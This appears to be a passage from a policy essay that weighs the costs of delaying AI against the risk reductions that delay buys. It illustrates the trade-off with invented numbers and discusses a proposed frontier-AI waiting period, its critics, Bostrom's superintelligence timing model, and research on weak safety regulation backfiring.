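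The principle applies to AI better than the numbers do. A regulator should accept more risk when people urgently need a product and less when the product could do great harm. But someone dying of pancreatic cancer can choose to take an unproven drug and bears most of the danger, whereas people whose hospital loses its computers to an AI-assisted attack did not choose the risk.

### A test for delay

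A rule that delays something is worth having if the harm it prevents, on average, is greater than what people lose by waiting:

cut in the probability of harm × size of the harm > yearly benefit × years of delay + compliance cost

Suppose a new kind of AI would save 100,000 lives a year but might cause a disaster that kills 10 million people. (These figures are invented, and the example ignores compliance costs.) If a rule delays the AI by 75 days, about 20,500 people die whom the AI would have saved. To prevent as many deaths on average, the rule must reduce the probability of the disaster by about 0.2 percentage points, for example from 3% to 2.8%.

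| Delay | Lives lost by waiting | Cut in risk needed |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 3,800 | 0.04 percentage points |
| 75 days | 20,500 | 0.2 percentage points |
| 1 year | 100,000 | 1 percentage point |
| 20 years | 2 million | 20 percentage points |

To be worthwhile, a 20-year halt must reduce the risk almost 100 times as much as a 75-day delay. If the risk starts at 1%, a 75-day delay is worthwhile if it removes about a fifth of that risk. A 20-year halt would not be worthwhile even if it removed all of the risk, because it would cause two million deaths and prevent 100,000 on average. An opponent who describes a short delay as a halt can therefore make a reasonable rule look absurd. A supporter who asks for a brief pause but sets no end date makes the opposite mistake of treating a possible halt as a short delay.

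The answer also depends on the size of the harm. If the worst disaster would kill 10,000 people, a 75-day delay would cause more deaths than it could prevent. Compliance cost matters less than delay in this example, because if the government values preventing a death at $10 million, $1 billion of paperwork is equivalent to only 100 deaths.

The yearly benefit should include only the lives that the delayed product would have saved. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that 170,000 people die every day. That is nearly 13 million deaths over 75 days, more than the disaster in the example would cause. But all those deaths count as a cost of delay only if the AI would have prevented every death starting on its first day.

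### Amodei's waiting period

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a law on frontier AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026. The law would require companies to assess risks, submit to outside testing and admit independent evaluators to their offices. It would also set a waiting period, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. Amodei wants to prevent AI systems from designing their successors without human understanding. He rejects a general pause because he thinks it is infeasible, fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, and believes companies can build such AI safely.

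As worded, the waiting period would not stop a company from selling the new model or a hospital from using it. Its main drawback would be that future models arrive later. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the wait began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement in a model, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. Both estimates are the middle of a wide range.

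If the technology saved a hypothetical 100,000 lives a year, a delay of 3.5 to 5 months would result in 29,000 to 42,000 more deaths. To offset those deaths, the delay would have to cut the risk of the disaster that kills 10 million people by 0.3–0.4 percentage points, up to twice the reduction needed for a single 75-day delay.

Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic had chosen to postpone a training run. The run started six weeks late, but other research continued, so Lifland estimates that the delay will set back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new leading model to improve future ones. Lifland expects that keeping this up throughout a period of rapid progress would cause a delay of two to four weeks. The stated length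 of a delay can therefore be a poor guide to its cost and benefit.

Some critics think the proposal is far too weak. Lifland welcomes a waiting period but believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants the United States to pause AI research and try to negotiate an international agreement. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic's 14-day wait to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon at 85 km/h instead of 90. He supposes that six more generations of Anthropic's models might follow once AI begins to improve itself rapidly, in which case the waits would add only 12 weeks in total. A delay that barely slows progress can still fail the test if it hardly reduces the risk.

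Supporters of the delay therefore need to estimate how much it would reduce the risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

Other critics object to how Amodei wants to slow development. Responding to his September essay, David Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI that they could simply agree not to build superintelligence. Constantin reports that he also told them not to ask the government to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". But a voluntary agreement would not bind a competitor that refused to join, which is the main reason to require a waiting period by law.

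Karpf doubted that the evaluators in the September plan could be independent without government enforcement. He compared them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse, and predicted that underpaid evaluators would apply for jobs at the companies they were checking. The November outline addresses part of this objection by making evaluators compulsory, but evaluators could still want jobs at those companies.

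The outline would also allow delays much longer than 90 days. An agency could extend the waiting period substantially, and the government could block a model's training or release if the risk was unacceptable. Opponents could fairly ask how long a block might last and who could lift it, though they would be wrong to call the waiting period itself a halt.

### Extinction, income and longer lives

The simple test becomes much less useful if the possible harm is human extinction. With eight billion lives at stake, the 75-day delay in the example would be worthwhile if it cut the risk by about 1 in 390,000. The 20-year halt would have to cut it by only 1 in 4,000. Nobody can estimate the effect of a rule that precisely, so its supporters could justify almost any delay by assuming a tiny reduction in risk.

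Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, add that the benefits of powerful AI could be as extreme as the harms, since it might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. They also doubt that restrictions in democracies would reduce the long-run danger if research continued in authoritarian states.

Economists have asked how much risk of extinction faster growth could justify. Bostrom summarises two papers on this by Charles Jones. In 2016 Jones argued that as people get richer, extra spending adds less to their lives while extra years of life remain valuable. A rich society might therefore be right to slow growth or redirect research towards safety. In 2024 he modelled a society choosing how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but has a constant yearly chance of killing everyone. The best choice depended heavily on how quickly the value of extra income falls as people get richer.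 Society could accept much more risk if the AI also reduced deaths from other causes.

Suppose life at today's income is worth 6 units, and every doubling of income adds 0.7 units. Ten doublings would raise the total to 13, so a person might accept up to a 54% risk of death to get them. But if the first doubling adds 0.5 units and each later one adds half as much as the one before, no amount of growth can add more than 1 unit. That person should then accept a risk of at most about 14%. Doubling the length of life could justify a risk of up to 50% in either case, if each year is as good as the last. A claim that AI will cure diseases is therefore a stronger reason to accept danger than a claim that it will make people richer.

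Bostrom's paper treats longer lives as the main benefit of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal condition. In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it, because medicine would keep their risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. Launching it immediately would then increase life expectancy if the chance of its killing everyone were below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

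These limits apply to a choice between launching now and never launching, so they are not an argument against a short delay. In the same model, a person has about a 0.5% chance of dying during a 75-day wait. The wait would therefore increase life expectancy if it cut the risk of catastrophe by roughly half a percentage point.

Bostrom then models when to launch superintelligence. If the initial risk is low, it is usually best to launch as soon as possible, while at higher risks it is usually best to wait, typically for less than ten years. Giving less weight to future years of life favours a longer wait, while expecting a much better life after superintelligence generally favours a shorter one. Under many of the assumptions he tries, the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than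 good.

His model counts only people alive today, so it gives no weight to future generations who would never exist if humanity went extinct. Including them would favour more caution. An online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* opens with a warning that other important factors would affect the best date. Häggström nevertheless treats the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. But the paper supports a pause before deployment, which makes it closer to a case for staged release than a case against all delay.

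### Learning, rivals and who bears the loss

Waiting reduces risk only if people use the time to make the technology safer. In Bostrom's model, an early launch makes sense when safety research is very slow, because waiting achieves little, and also when it is very fast, because most of the danger disappears quickly. The longest waits make sense when research is fairly slow but still useful.

Some dangers may appear only when people use a product. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, models two competing technologies and assumes that society can discover their harms only through use. Suppose one of them has an estimated 20% chance of being harmful. If half the economy uses it for a period and no harm appears, the estimate falls to 11%. Under a ban, nobody uses it and the estimate stays at 20%. Gans concludes that making companies pay for harm afterwards often works better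 than restricting technologies in advance.

This is a good argument against long bans on products whose harms are limited. It is weaker for disasters, because Gans's main case covers harms at most twice as large as the gain from one step of improvement. No company could pay for a disaster that killed millions. Developers can also discover some dangers before release, as Moonshot did when it tested Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability.

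When rivals ignore a safety rule, its benefit shrinks more than the harm from delay does. Suppose a 75-day delay would cut the risk by 0.5 percentage points if every developer obeyed it, but 70% of that reduction depends on foreign developers who ignore it. The delay then cuts the risk by only 0.15 points, too little to make up for the 20,500 lives lost to the delay in the example. An agreement between governments could make the same delay worthwhile.

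The test also adds up lives without distinguishing whose they are. Delay mostly harms people who are already ill or old, while a disaster could kill anyone, including children with most of their lives ahead of them. Bostrom finds that giving extra weight to those who are worst off favours an earlier launch. A legislature can reduce this conflict by exempting urgent uses. Amodei's waiting period comes close to this, since medical researchers could use a new model while its developer waited to use it for AI research.

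### How a weak rule can reduce safety

Legislators who are unsure whether a strict rule is justified often pass a weaker version. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how the weaker rule could make products less safe. In the paper's model, one company develops a general AI model, and another adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. Both invest in safety, and they share the revenue.

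A simple version with invented numbers shows why. Suppose each unit of safety in the finished product earns each company $1 million. The cost of adding safety rises with the square of the amount a company adds, so half a unit costs it $250,000 and a whole unit costs $1 million. Without regulation, each company profits most by adding half a unit, and the product has 1 unit of safety.

Now a law requires the company that adapts the model to sell a product with at least 0.9 units of safety. The developer can stop spending on safety, because its partner has to reach 0.9 anyway. The developer's profit rises from $750,000 to $900,000, its partner's profit falls to $90,000, and the product is less safe than before the law.

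Regulating both companies can solve the problem. If the rules require 0.55 units from the developer and 1.1 in the finished product, each company adds 0.55. The product becomes safer, and each company's profit rises to about $800,000. Neither would have spent the extra money alone, because it would have paid the whole cost and received only half of the extra revenue.

The result is a reason to be careful with the popular proposal to regulate uses of AI instead of the models. But it assumes that customers will pay more for safer products and that regulators can measure safety and enforce the minimum. A criminal who downloads a model's weights will not meet any safety standard. The result also concerns weak rules that apply only to companies adapting a model, so it does not show that California's SB 53, which regulates developers, has backfired.

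### Preparing to regulate later

Winter and Bullock believe that governments can reduce the danger with almost no delay. Their strategy, "radical optionality", is to avoid overregulating AI now while preparing to regulate it well if that becomes necessary. Governments would hire experts, arrange secure testing, collect information from companies and create flexible legal powers. These preparations take years, so a government that waited for clear evidence of danger would probably start too late.

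This approach causes almost no delay, so under the test even a small reduction in risk would justify it. Winter and Bullock would spend almost unlimited public money on it. They argue that a measure with a 95% chance of being useless could still be worthwhile, because the stakes may be as high as in the Industrial Revolution.

Their approach is a sensible answer to uncertainty about the figures, but expertise can prevent a disaster only if officials act on what they learn. Flexible powers could also do considerable harm if officials used them badly. The June 2026 export controls on Anthropic show how quickly a government can halt a product. Winter and Bullock themselves warn that regulatory systems are hard to change once they exist, which would also be true of a new agency.

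### If institutions set the pace

The cost of delay depends on how soon people would have benefited without it. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5–10 years, so for him even a short delay might lead to many deaths. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect AI to transform society, but they think the pace will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how capable the models are. *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy* (Neely, 2026) summarises their example from medicine, in which AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years.

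Delaying a model can do harm even when drug trials are slow. If a model arrives 75 days late and finds a promising drug 75 days late, an eight-year trial of that drug will also finish 75 days late. The delay is harmless only if the drug would have had to wait anyway, for example because hospitals had no room for another trial. If such queues would have held up four-fifths of the benefits in the earlier example, the 75-day delay would lead to the loss of about 4,100 lives instead of 20,500, and it would need to cut the risk by only 0.04 percentage points to offset that loss.

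On this view, someone who wants to save lives may achieve more by changing institutions than by opposing AI rules. If drug trials were a year shorter and just as reliable, every new drug would arrive a year sooner, which is almost five times as long as a 75-day delay. The FDA reviewed drugs faster after 1992, which shows that some of the waiting is avoidable.

Some harms may arrive faster than the benefits. For example, criminals can adopt new hacking tools sooner than hospitals can defend against them. A delay would help most where this gap is wide, provided the hospitals used the time to repair their systems. Kapoor and colleagues call this kind of resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.
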